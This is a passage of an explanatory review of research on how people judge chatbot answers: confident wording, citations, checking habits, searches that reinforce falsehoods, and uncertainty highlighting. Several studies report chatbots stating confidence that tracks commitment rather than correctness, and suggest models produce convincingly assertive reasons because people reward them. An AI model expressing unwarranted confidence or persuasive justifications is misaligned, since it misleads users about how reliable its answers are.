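Fluency is harder to study on its own. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more fluent and plausible, but a plausible mistake is hard to spot in any style. Fluency can also hardly help a reader choose between a current chatbot's answers, since almost all of them are fluent.

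### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of each answer. Readers were much more confident in answers with surer wording, even though the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 65% to 69%. People can therefore make good use of expressions of doubt when these reflect the model's confidence. The models' ordinary explanations helped them much less.

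Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people may choose the more convincing ones. Alternatively, a model that has already produced an answer may then produce whatever text best fits it, including assertive reasons. The second idea is consistent with the main finding of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), that a model's stated confidence is tied more closely to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. If that finding holds widely, a chatbot's "I'm sure" is weak evidence that its answer is right.

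### Links and citations

A link could be a much better cue than tone because the reader can open it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines for adults. The researchers randomly assigned groups to see the answers with links, without links, or formatted as ordinary search results and described as not written by AI. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

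Links raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no detectable difference to trust. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad link did not noticeably reduce their trust.

One of Google's answers was wrong even without tampering. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links significantly increased trust in this answer too.

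The increase of 0.09 points is real but too small to convince many sceptics, and participants had little reason to open links for questions they hadn't asked. Other people's approval mattered more. When the researchers added an invented percentage of users who had found the answers helpful, trust was 0.21 points lower with percentages between 5 and 35 than with those between 65 and 95.

Li and Aral also report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was only 0.04 points and lost statistical significance in one of their robustness tests. People were somewhat less willing to share text they believed an AI had written, and that result held up. But telling people that AI wrote an answer seems to have very little effect on how much they believe it.

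In a smaller experiment, people did react to the quality of citations. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and added no citations, one or five to the answers. Some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones, and five increased it no more than one did. Participants had to move the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and they did so for only about 10% of the answers that had citations. The result may differ from Li and Aral's because readers are more likely to notice when every citation is irrelevant than when only one is.

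Miroyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the votes they collected. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting citations were (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and the researchers used a language model to judge which citations were relevant in a sample of about 800 conversations.

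Specialists seem to be harder to impress. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that, after allowing for length and content, researchers favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, experts also marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list.

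Citations can also help other readers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones. People who notice a link but don't open it are reassured without seeing the evidence on the cited page.

### Answers that "make sense"

Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, watched 22 people research four health questions with a search engine and a chatbot side by side. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources. Participants answered each question yes or no before and after researching it, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and thought aloud. The correct answers came from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence.

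| Question and correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? (Yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (Yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help with female subfertility? (No) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help with low back pain? (No) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

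Participants' confidence rose on all four questions, including the two where their answers got worse. They ended up slightly more confident about the traction question, which 14% got right, than about the melatonin question, which 95% got right.

Nearly all the final errors were beliefs that a treatment worked when it didn't. By the end, most participants believed that each of the four treatments worked, but only two did. One possible reason is that an explanation of how a treatment is supposed to work can sound like evidence that it does. One participant accepted a chatbot answer because it "sounds logical". Another called the chatbot's answers "solid" and said they "make sense", then got the question wrong.

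Mayerhofer and colleagues conclude that people misplaced their trust in both tools, especially the chatbot. But the accuracy figures don't show that the chatbot misled people more. People who used only the chatbot were right in 13 of 17 cases, and those who used only the search engine were right in 20 of 26, nearly the same rate. People who used both were right in only 21 of 45 cases, but they tended to use both on the two questions that most people got wrong.

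An answer often makes sense to people because it fits what they already think. Several participants compared what they found with their own knowledge, and one remarked, "That already confirms it for me." This is a sensible test for someone who knows the subject, but most of these participants had started out unsure. Mayerhofer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Capra and Arguello in which people accepted unfamiliar claims from a chatbot because it also gave facts they recognised. A few correct facts are some evidence that a source is competent, but they are weaker evidence for a language model, which can be right about common facts and still invent rare ones.

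Prior beliefs are most misleading when the chatbot makes the same mistake as the reader. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an AI system. They answered correctly 67% of the time when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong, yet they tended to be more confident on the questions it got wrong. The researchers suggest that people's own intuitions may have been wrong on those questions too.

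### Past experience with the tool

Catching a chatbot in an error should help users judge when to trust it. Ryser and colleagues asked ChatGPT users in German-speaking countries how hallucinations had affected their trust. Trust had not changed for 49% of them, while 20% reported a small decrease and 31% a significant one.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the context instead of becoming generally distrustful. Some replies fit this conclusion. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Others had broader doubts. One felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey. Reactions varied, and only about one in nine participants described adjusting their trust to the situation.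 The most common reaction was no change.

People can reasonably keep the same level of trust after seeing a chatbot make an error. Of those surveyed, 82% already knew that chatbots hallucinate, and they learn little from one more error. The survey itself also produced part of the 31%, because some participants lost trust only when they saw its example.

People can learn from experience only about the mistakes they notice. About two thirds of the participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of this group had recognised them by the content's poor quality. Anyone relying on that sign would miss well-written errors. One participant had noticed no hallucinations but couldn't "rule out being affected".

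People who trust a chatbot less when the stakes are higher can limit the damage from its mistakes. To predict those mistakes, they would also have to learn from past errors which kinds of question it gets wrong.

### Cues on a results page

A search engine gives people more information for judging an answer. In a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, 14 of the 22 participants considered where a page came from, and seven looked at its date. One picked out Cochrane as a good source, and another dismissed a page from 2017 as too old. Some looked for agreement between sources and stopped once they found two that matched.

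These tactics had no visible effect on accuracy. The correlation between using at least one of them and giving the right answer was 0.03, practically zero. People may have checked more when a question was hard, which would hide some of the benefit, and 88 short research sessions is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people judge well whenever they have sources in front of them.

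Each of these cues can mislead. A respected publisher can repeat a false story, as *The Telegraph* did with the Chinese cargo planes. A recent page may be less careful than an old review. The first link in Google's results tends to come from a more credible site than the links below it, but Mayerhofer and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the order of results changed what people believed, and others in which a highlighted snippet at the top swayed people without their realising it.

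Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Two websites may have copied the same press release. One of Mayerhofer and colleagues' participants was reassured when the chatbot's replies matched what they had found elsewhere, but a model trained on web pages will often repeat claims from those pages. If someone reads on three sites that cooked rice keeps for four days and then gets the same answer from a chatbot, all four answers may come from the same source.

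### When weak cues do more harm than good

People who mostly believe a chatbot are not necessarily being careless, since acting on weak suspicions about an accurate tool can make things worse.

The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiments had a discrimination of about 59%. For someone who either accepts or rejects each answer, this amounts to accepting right answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Suppose such a user accepts 90% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones, and finds the right answer elsewhere 60% of the time after rejecting one. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, the user's final accuracy is 64%, so even weak cues help. The user's accuracy rises to 88% with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, but believing every answer would have given 90%.

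Contradictions are a more promising cue, because an answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. PaperTrail lists visible inconsistencies among the signs of unreliability that researchers have identified. However, people can notice that something is wrong with an answer without knowing the right one. In the study of AI companions, people reacted to inconsistent explanations, but their own answers were no more accurate as a result.

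As chatbots improve, people have more reason to trust them in general but more trouble finding the answers that are wrong. Out of 1,000 answers from the more accurate chatbot, the user in the example would reject 90 of the right ones and believe 72 of the 100 wrong ones.

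## When do people check a chatbot's answer, and does checking help?

Someone who can't tell from the text whether an answer is right can look for evidence elsewhere. This helps only if they check the answers that are wrong and find a better source. But people seem to check mostly out of habit or because of their general opinion of chatbots, and the second source may be wrong too.

### What people say about checking

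*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked a chatbot's answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Most often, they looked for more information online, opened the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written on the subject. Few compared several chatbots.

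When asked why they checked, 58.5% of respondents said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing them on, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important. Effort also affects whether people check. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that when in a rush they would click on a source but probably not read it, because "I would have to do extra work".

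One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey of ChatGPT users said they were more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when it seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons. The third works only if wrong answers tend to look wrong, and readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were not much better than chance at spotting wrong answers. Another survey participant checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear". About 11% said they never checked.

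People may check chatbots less than they check search engines. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 people in several countries where they had looked for health information in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked or followed it.

| Source | Users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
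| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious. That fits the last column but not the one before it, since cautious people would probably check more. Perhaps people who didn't plan to act on an answer saw no reason to check it. Chatbot users also asked about less worrying things. Only 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. Someone who searches every week also has many more chances to cross-check at least once in a year than someone who has tried a chatbot twice.

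The sample is also small and dates from May 2024. Only 12 chatbot users had cross-checked anything, so the true rate among similar users could plausibly be from 11% to 30%. All the participants were paid online workers, who tend to be comfortable with technology.

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a larger and more recent poll on a narrower question, found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots this way in the past year. KFF, a health policy organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults. About 42% of those who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Some of them may have checked the advice on a health website, and some questions about diet or exercise don't need a doctor.

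### What people did when researchers watched

Surveys like these rely on people to remember and report their own habits. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded what people did. In it, 199 people answered six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, could search the web and gave links. The researchers made its first answer right on three questions and wrong on the other three, and varied which three from person to person.

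One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered that it was a mosquito. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, and participants could delete any they didn't want to share.

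People tended to check every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. They found almost all of these pages themselves, and only 1% were links from the chatbot. Most participants never wrote to the chatbot, and most never opened another AI source, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary.

This may be consistent with the 94.7% who told Warren and colleagues that they checked only some of the time, because the survey covered everything people ask a chatbot, while the experiment consisted of six similar trivia questions in one sitting. Someone who checks selectively in everyday life could still have checked all six answers if their rule is to look up unfamiliar facts, or none if they never bother with trivia. The experiment shows that people differ a great deal in how readily they check this kind of answer,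 but it can't show how they choose between checking a trivia answer and a medical one.

Trust was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary pages, somewhat less likely to open other AI sources, and more likely to put further questions to the same chatbot. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found three of them wrong would have good reason to report low trust. The link may therefore exist partly because checking lowered trust, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of trust on checking.

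People were about as likely to open ordinary pages when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (coefficient 0.02, *p* = 0.92). They were more likely to open them when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. However, they rated the difficulty after answering, so a search that contradicted the chatbot could have raised the rating.

A second experiment supports the finding that people don't check wrong answers more than right ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Links and a Google search panel appeared beside each answer. The 48 participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty did not differ significantly in how much they checked right and wrong answers, but they agreed with about 82% of the right answers and about half of the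 wrong ones.

People can therefore benefit from checking even when they don't know where the errors are, because a search is more likely to turn up a contradiction when the answer is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't compare people who checked with people who didn't, so some of the difference may have come from reading the answers carefully. Their participants all had degrees and some familiarity with data analysis, so they may have checked more skilfully than most people would.

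### Who got the questions right

To find out who did well, Yazan and colleagues analysed the questions where the chatbot's first answer was right separately from those where it was wrong. In the table, a positive number means people with more of the characteristic had better odds of choosing the right answer, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Characteristic | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
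|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54* | −0.37* |
| Thinking the question was hard for the chatbot | −1.55* | 0.91* |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 0.35* | −0.45* |
| Knowing AI terms such as "token" | −0.15 | 0.41* |
| Number of other AI sources opened | 0.53* | 0.11 |
| Number of ordinary pages opened | −0.14 | 0.08 |

People who trusted the chatbot agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped them on some questions and hurt them on others, and over all six questions the two effects roughly cancelled out. People who doubted whether the chatbot could handle a question were less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones.

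Across all six questions, people who opened more AI sources were more accurate, while the number of ordinary web pages they opened made no detectable difference. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search, but their results don't establish this. Participants chose their own sources, and those who consulted several AI tools may have been better at this kind of task for other reasons.

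The researchers split the number of AI sources into two parts. A person's average over the six questions strongly predicted accuracy (*p* < 0.001), but how far they went above or below that average on a particular question did not (*p* = 0.98). So frequent users of other AI tools did better than other people, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. If the AI sources were supplying the right answers, we would expect some improvement on those questions. But people may also consult more sources when they are struggling, which would hide a benefit.

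The choice of questions may explain why ordinary pages didn't help. The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Anyone who looked up the question was likely to find support for the error. One question was which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The right answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries put Venezuela ahead of it. A web search should help much more when the answer is undisputed.

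Some of the right answers are also debatable. The hardest question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The expected answer was 2009, for France, but Estonia had given internet access a legal basis in 2000, so a careful person could read about both and choose the one counted as wrong.

The chatbot's error rate also limits how far the results apply to everyday use. Half of its six answers were wrong, so a person who checked them all would come across three errors. Yazan and colleagues count some of this constant checking as underreliance, but checking an answer is different from rejecting it, and checking everything was sensible with such a poor chatbot. Chatbots are right far more often in ordinary use, so someone who checked every answer would do the same work but find few errors.

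The participants may also have been unusual. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attributed to the browser extension. People willing to have their browsing recorded may check answers more or less often than others, and knowing about the recording may have changed how participants behaved.

### Does a friendly chatbot get more agreement?

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how much people agree with it. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words, emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

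People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers significantly more often (a coefficient of 0.72, *p* = 0.030). For right answers, the difference was just short of statistical significance (0.66, *p* = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth leads people to agree when the chatbot is wrong, probably because conflicting sources made them unsure.

But the two coefficients are nearly the same. In both cases, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person agreed, and the difference is far too small to show that warmth works differently on wrong answers. Warmth may simply make people agree more in general. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (0.47, *p* = 0.077).

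If warmth makes users more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, the effect on their accuracy depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose a user accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and after rejecting an answer finds the right one elsewhere 60% of the time. Doubling the odds of agreement raises the acceptance rates to 89% and 67%. With a chatbot that is right half the time, the user's final accuracy falls from 61% to 58%. With one that is right 90% of the time, it rises from 86% to 88%. In both cases, the user believes more of the chatbot's errors and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

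Hardly anyone thought tone had influenced them. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those disliked it. Ordinary chatbots may already have much of the effect of a warm tone, since even the neutral version scored 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the friendly one.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

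Looking something up can also leave people more convinced of a falsehood. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. In most of them, the articles were no more than three days old. The correct verdicts came from professional fact-checkers who rated the same articles. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true.

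| Experiment | When people searched | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before giving a verdict | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | After a first verdict | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3, the same articles months later | After a first verdict | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4, on COVID-19 | After a first verdict | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5, with browser tracking | Before giving a verdict | +10.7 | +15 |

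Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the first and last, it increased belief in true articles slightly more, so people became a little better at telling the two apart. In the other three, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, so people became worse at telling them apart. Those three compared people's verdicts before and after a search, and some people might have changed their minds simply because they were answering a second time. The first and last don't have this problem because they compared separate groups.

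In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had recognised a false article as false rated it as true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it then rated it as false.

The likely cause is the information people found when they searched. On some topics, few reliable pages match a search and unreliable ones fill the results, which researchers call a data void. Reputable outlets may never cover an invented event, and fact-checkers often take days or weeks to respond, if they respond at all. Meanwhile, unreliable sites copy the story from one another, and a person who finds it on three sites may take this as confirmation.

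In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the first ten Google results. When people searched about false articles, 38% got at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, because people's search terms affected their results.

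When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from the article itself appearing in the results. Without it, the figures were 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included this phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Reliable publishers had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led mostly to sites that repeated the story. People with less digital literacy were more likely to search for the headline or address.

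A chatbot's wrong answer could cause the same problem if the user pastes its wording into a search engine. But people rarely ask chatbots about three-day-old rumours, and plenty of reliable pages answer most everyday questions. Google's results have also changed since these experiments and now often start with an AI summary.

Searching can also correct people. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. After searching, they rated the content less believable (2.1 on average, down from 2.5) and trusted the speakers less. The fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues, also about COVID-19, found the opposite, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether a search helps.

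### What checking costs

People use chatbots largely to save time, but checking the answers uses up some of the time saved. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong measured how much. Fifteen young adults judged GPT-3.5's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about Alzheimer's disease. Twenty-eight of the answers were right and two were deliberately wrong. The participants judged each answer first on its own and later with ten Google results beside it.

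With the search results, the average time per question rose from 39 to 82 seconds, adding about 22 minutes over the whole set. Participants overlooked about two fewer right answers, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones, an average of 1.5 out of two instead of 1.0. That increase was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). People who followed more links tended to accept fewer wrong answers, while a quick look at the results seemed to encourage people to accept errors. These figures are rough because there were only 15 participants and two wrong answers.

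In a car-shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, a task took 1.6 minutes with the AI tool and 3.4 with a search engine. If each check takes as long as a full search, someone who checks more than about half of the AI tool's answers would save time by using the search engine from the start. Checks can be much shorter than that, such as a glance at a clinic's website to confirm its phone number.

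The next table applies these times to 1,000 questions, 100 of which the chatbot gets wrong. It assumes that a check corrects 60% of wrong answers and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The third row uses Ben from the earlier invented example. The 200 answers he doubts most include 84 of the 100 errors.

| Answers the user checks | Total time | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 100 |
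| 200 at random | 38 hours | 88 |
| The 200 that Ben doubts most | 38 hours | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 83 hours | 40 |

A user who checks everything spends more time than the 57 hours that searching alone would take. One who checks nothing keeps all the time the chatbot saved but catches none of its errors. Ben gets most of the protection in about a fifth of the extra time, because he knows which answers to doubt. Participants in the two experiments that tracked checking were closer to the second row, since they checked right and wrong answers about equally often. Showing more clearly which answers are doubtful could move people towards the third row.

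People who can't tell which answers are wrong can still save their checks for questions where a mistake would matter most. In this example, checking a random answer has a 6% chance of correcting an error (10% of answers are wrong, and a check fixes 60% of those). A 3.4-minute check is therefore worthwhile only if a mistake would be at least as bad for the user as losing about an hour. If the chatbot were wrong only 2% of the time, the mistake would have to be as bad as losing nearly five hours. By this reasoning, people are right to leave most trivia unchecked and to look up how long rice keeps before serving it to a frail guest.

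### Checking one chatbot against another

Asking a second chatbot takes less effort than reading several web pages, and it can catch errors that the first one made by chance. It helps much less when both make the same mistake. If two chatbots are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so at most about one in 80 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's errors, that rises to about one in 18.

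Different chatbots are likely to make the same errors when they learn from similar text or find the same web pages. While preparing their questions, Yazan and colleagues noticed that both chatbots and AI summaries made mistakes when sources conflicted. For example, a well-known study of elephants recognising themselves in mirrors led many websites to claim that elephants were the first non-primates to do so, although dolphins had done it earlier. Chatbots sometimes repeated the claim, so a user who asked a second chatbot could easily have got the same wrong answer with a link to a different website.

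This may be why opening other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy mainly when the chatbot was already right. A second tool helps the user keep a right answer by agreeing with it, but can't be relied on to correct a wrong one if it draws on the same misleading pages. The two estimates, 0.53 and 0.11, are too imprecise to establish that the difference is real.

Participants did slightly better on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did (*p* = 0.037), although asking the same chatbot again looks like an even weaker check. The experiment may have made asking again more useful than it would normally be, because the researchers had asked the chatbot each question several times and kept one right and one wrong answer. A participant who saw the wrong answer was therefore using a model that could also produce the right one, which isn't true of a chatbot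 that gives the same wrong answer every time.

The way people use ordinary web pages also makes those pages a less independent check on a chatbot's answer. Many of Yazan and colleagues' participants looked for agreement between sources, and they always saw the chatbot's answer first. The researchers suspect that people often stopped at the first page that matched it, but they couldn't test this because they recorded which pages people opened, not what people read there. On the question about plants, someone who started with the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, and stopped at Wikipedia's list would have found that the two sources agreed.

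## What helps people tell reliable answers from unreliable ones?

People rarely notice a chatbot's errors from the text alone, and in experiments they checked right answers about as often as wrong ones. Designers have tried to help by colouring doubtful words, having chatbots express uncertainty, adding sources and displaying warnings. These measures work if people accept fewer wrong answers and still accept right ones. If they only make people more suspicious of everything, they replace overreliance with underreliance, which leaves people worse off when the chatbot is accurate.

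### Colouring doubtful numbers

In the car-shopping experiment where GPT-3.5 got the 4Runner wrong, everyone who received a wrong answer followed it. In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 Americans compare three pairs of SUVs using a tool that ran on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third saw doubtful measurements in red and the others in green.

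The colours came from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. When it writes "47.2 cubic feet", the probability of "47" shows how likely the model was to write "47" rather than something else. The tool coloured a measurement red if this probability was 50% or less, and green if it was higher.

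All three groups did well on the first two tasks. On the third, the tool's first reply often gave the wrong figure for cargo space. Of the people who saw plain text, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The highlights worked because they led people to follow up much more often when the answer was wrong, and only a little more often when it was right. In the plain-text group, 19 people started both the second and third tasks by asking for the complete comparison. Two of them followed up on the second task, where the answer was right, and two on the third, where it was wrong. With highlights, 5 of the 24 people who started this way followed up on the second task, and 15 of 31 did on the third.

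But checking was more effective than usual in this experiment. The researchers had given GPT-3 the true measurements for every query except the first in the third task, so a second query usually corrected the error, whereas a real chatbot may repeat it.

The method also fails when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. A token probability measures how well a number fits the model's training text, and a common mistake can fit very well. If many web pages give a car's cargo space with the seats up, the model may assign that figure a very high probability, and the tool will colour it green. Such an error could be harder to catch than one with no colour. A low probability can also be a false alarm, for instance when the model could have worded the same fact in several ways.

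Imperfect highlights can still be useful, depending on what people do with them. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a highlighting tool flags 65 of the 100 wrong answers and 135 of the right ones. (These numbers are invented, but they separate right from wrong about as well as the models' own confidence did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.)

| What the user does with the 200 flagged answers | Right answers out of 1,000 |
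|---|---|
| Accepts them like the others | 900 |
| Rejects them and searches instead, with a 60% success rate | 885 |
| Checks them, and drops only those that the check contradicts | 939 |

The last row assumes that a check fixes 60% of the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones unchanged. Two thirds of the flagged answers are correct, so a flag is a good reason to check an answer but a poor reason to reject it. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also made people reject correct answers more often.

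Highlighting did not help in a harder test. In the experiment with difficult medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues also showed three groups of 48 people how uncertain GPT-4o mini was. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and the third saw individual words shaded by token probability.

| Information about uncertainty | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
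|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Shading made people agree with the model significantly more often, but by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. None of the three displays made people's final answers more accurate. People who saw scores for each step opened the linked pages 32% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

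The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Spatharioti and colleagues made sure the errors came with low confidence, while Villavicencio and colleagues used whatever confidence the model produced, including high confidence in wrong answers. A red number also shows the user one thing to look up, whereas a paragraph with many shaded words leaves it unclear what to check. And the medical questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very sure got only half of them right.

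### Admitting doubt in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its reply. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most participants also saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. For one group, the researchers started half of the answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", whether or not the answer was right.

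People in this group agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no expression of doubt, and they were more accurate (72.8% versus 63.9%). Because the system was right on exactly half of the questions, these figures imply that they accepted roughly 15 percentage points fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. This estimate is rough because the averages come from statistical models, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that accuracy improved because people overrelied on the system less. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

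Doubt expressed at random helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, probably because it made them look elsewhere. People in the "I'm not sure" group reported using their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Checking can help even people who don't know where the errors are, so a prompt to check can be useful even when it appears at random. However, participants without any AI system got 74.2% right, so the wording did little more than undo the harm done by a very unreliable AI system. With a more accurate chatbot, random doubt would lead users to make many unnecessary searches.

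Labels had less effect when people could only look at the answer. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot reply about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some replies were badly wrong, such as those that recommended watering the plant every day or starting the drug at five times the usual dose. Among people who saw some statement of the chatbot's confidence, right replies scored 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. The scores were the same for replies labelled high-confidence and low-confidence, respectively, so the labels affected ratings as much as actual accuracy did, even though the researchers had assigned them without regard to accuracy. The labels shifted ratings of right and wrong replies about equally, which means a label can help only to the extent that the confidence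 estimate behind it is accurate.

People also disagree about what such a label means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One would skip checking an answer labeled with high confidence, because they took the label to mean that the chatbot had already checked it: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

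### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested sources and explanations separately. The researchers gave 308 Americans eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers wrote the replies with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search for themselves.

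The first two columns of figures in the table are Kim and colleagues' results. The other two are calculated from them and show how often people would end up with the right answer if the chatbot were right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Reply included | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy, chatbot 50% right | Final accuracy, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
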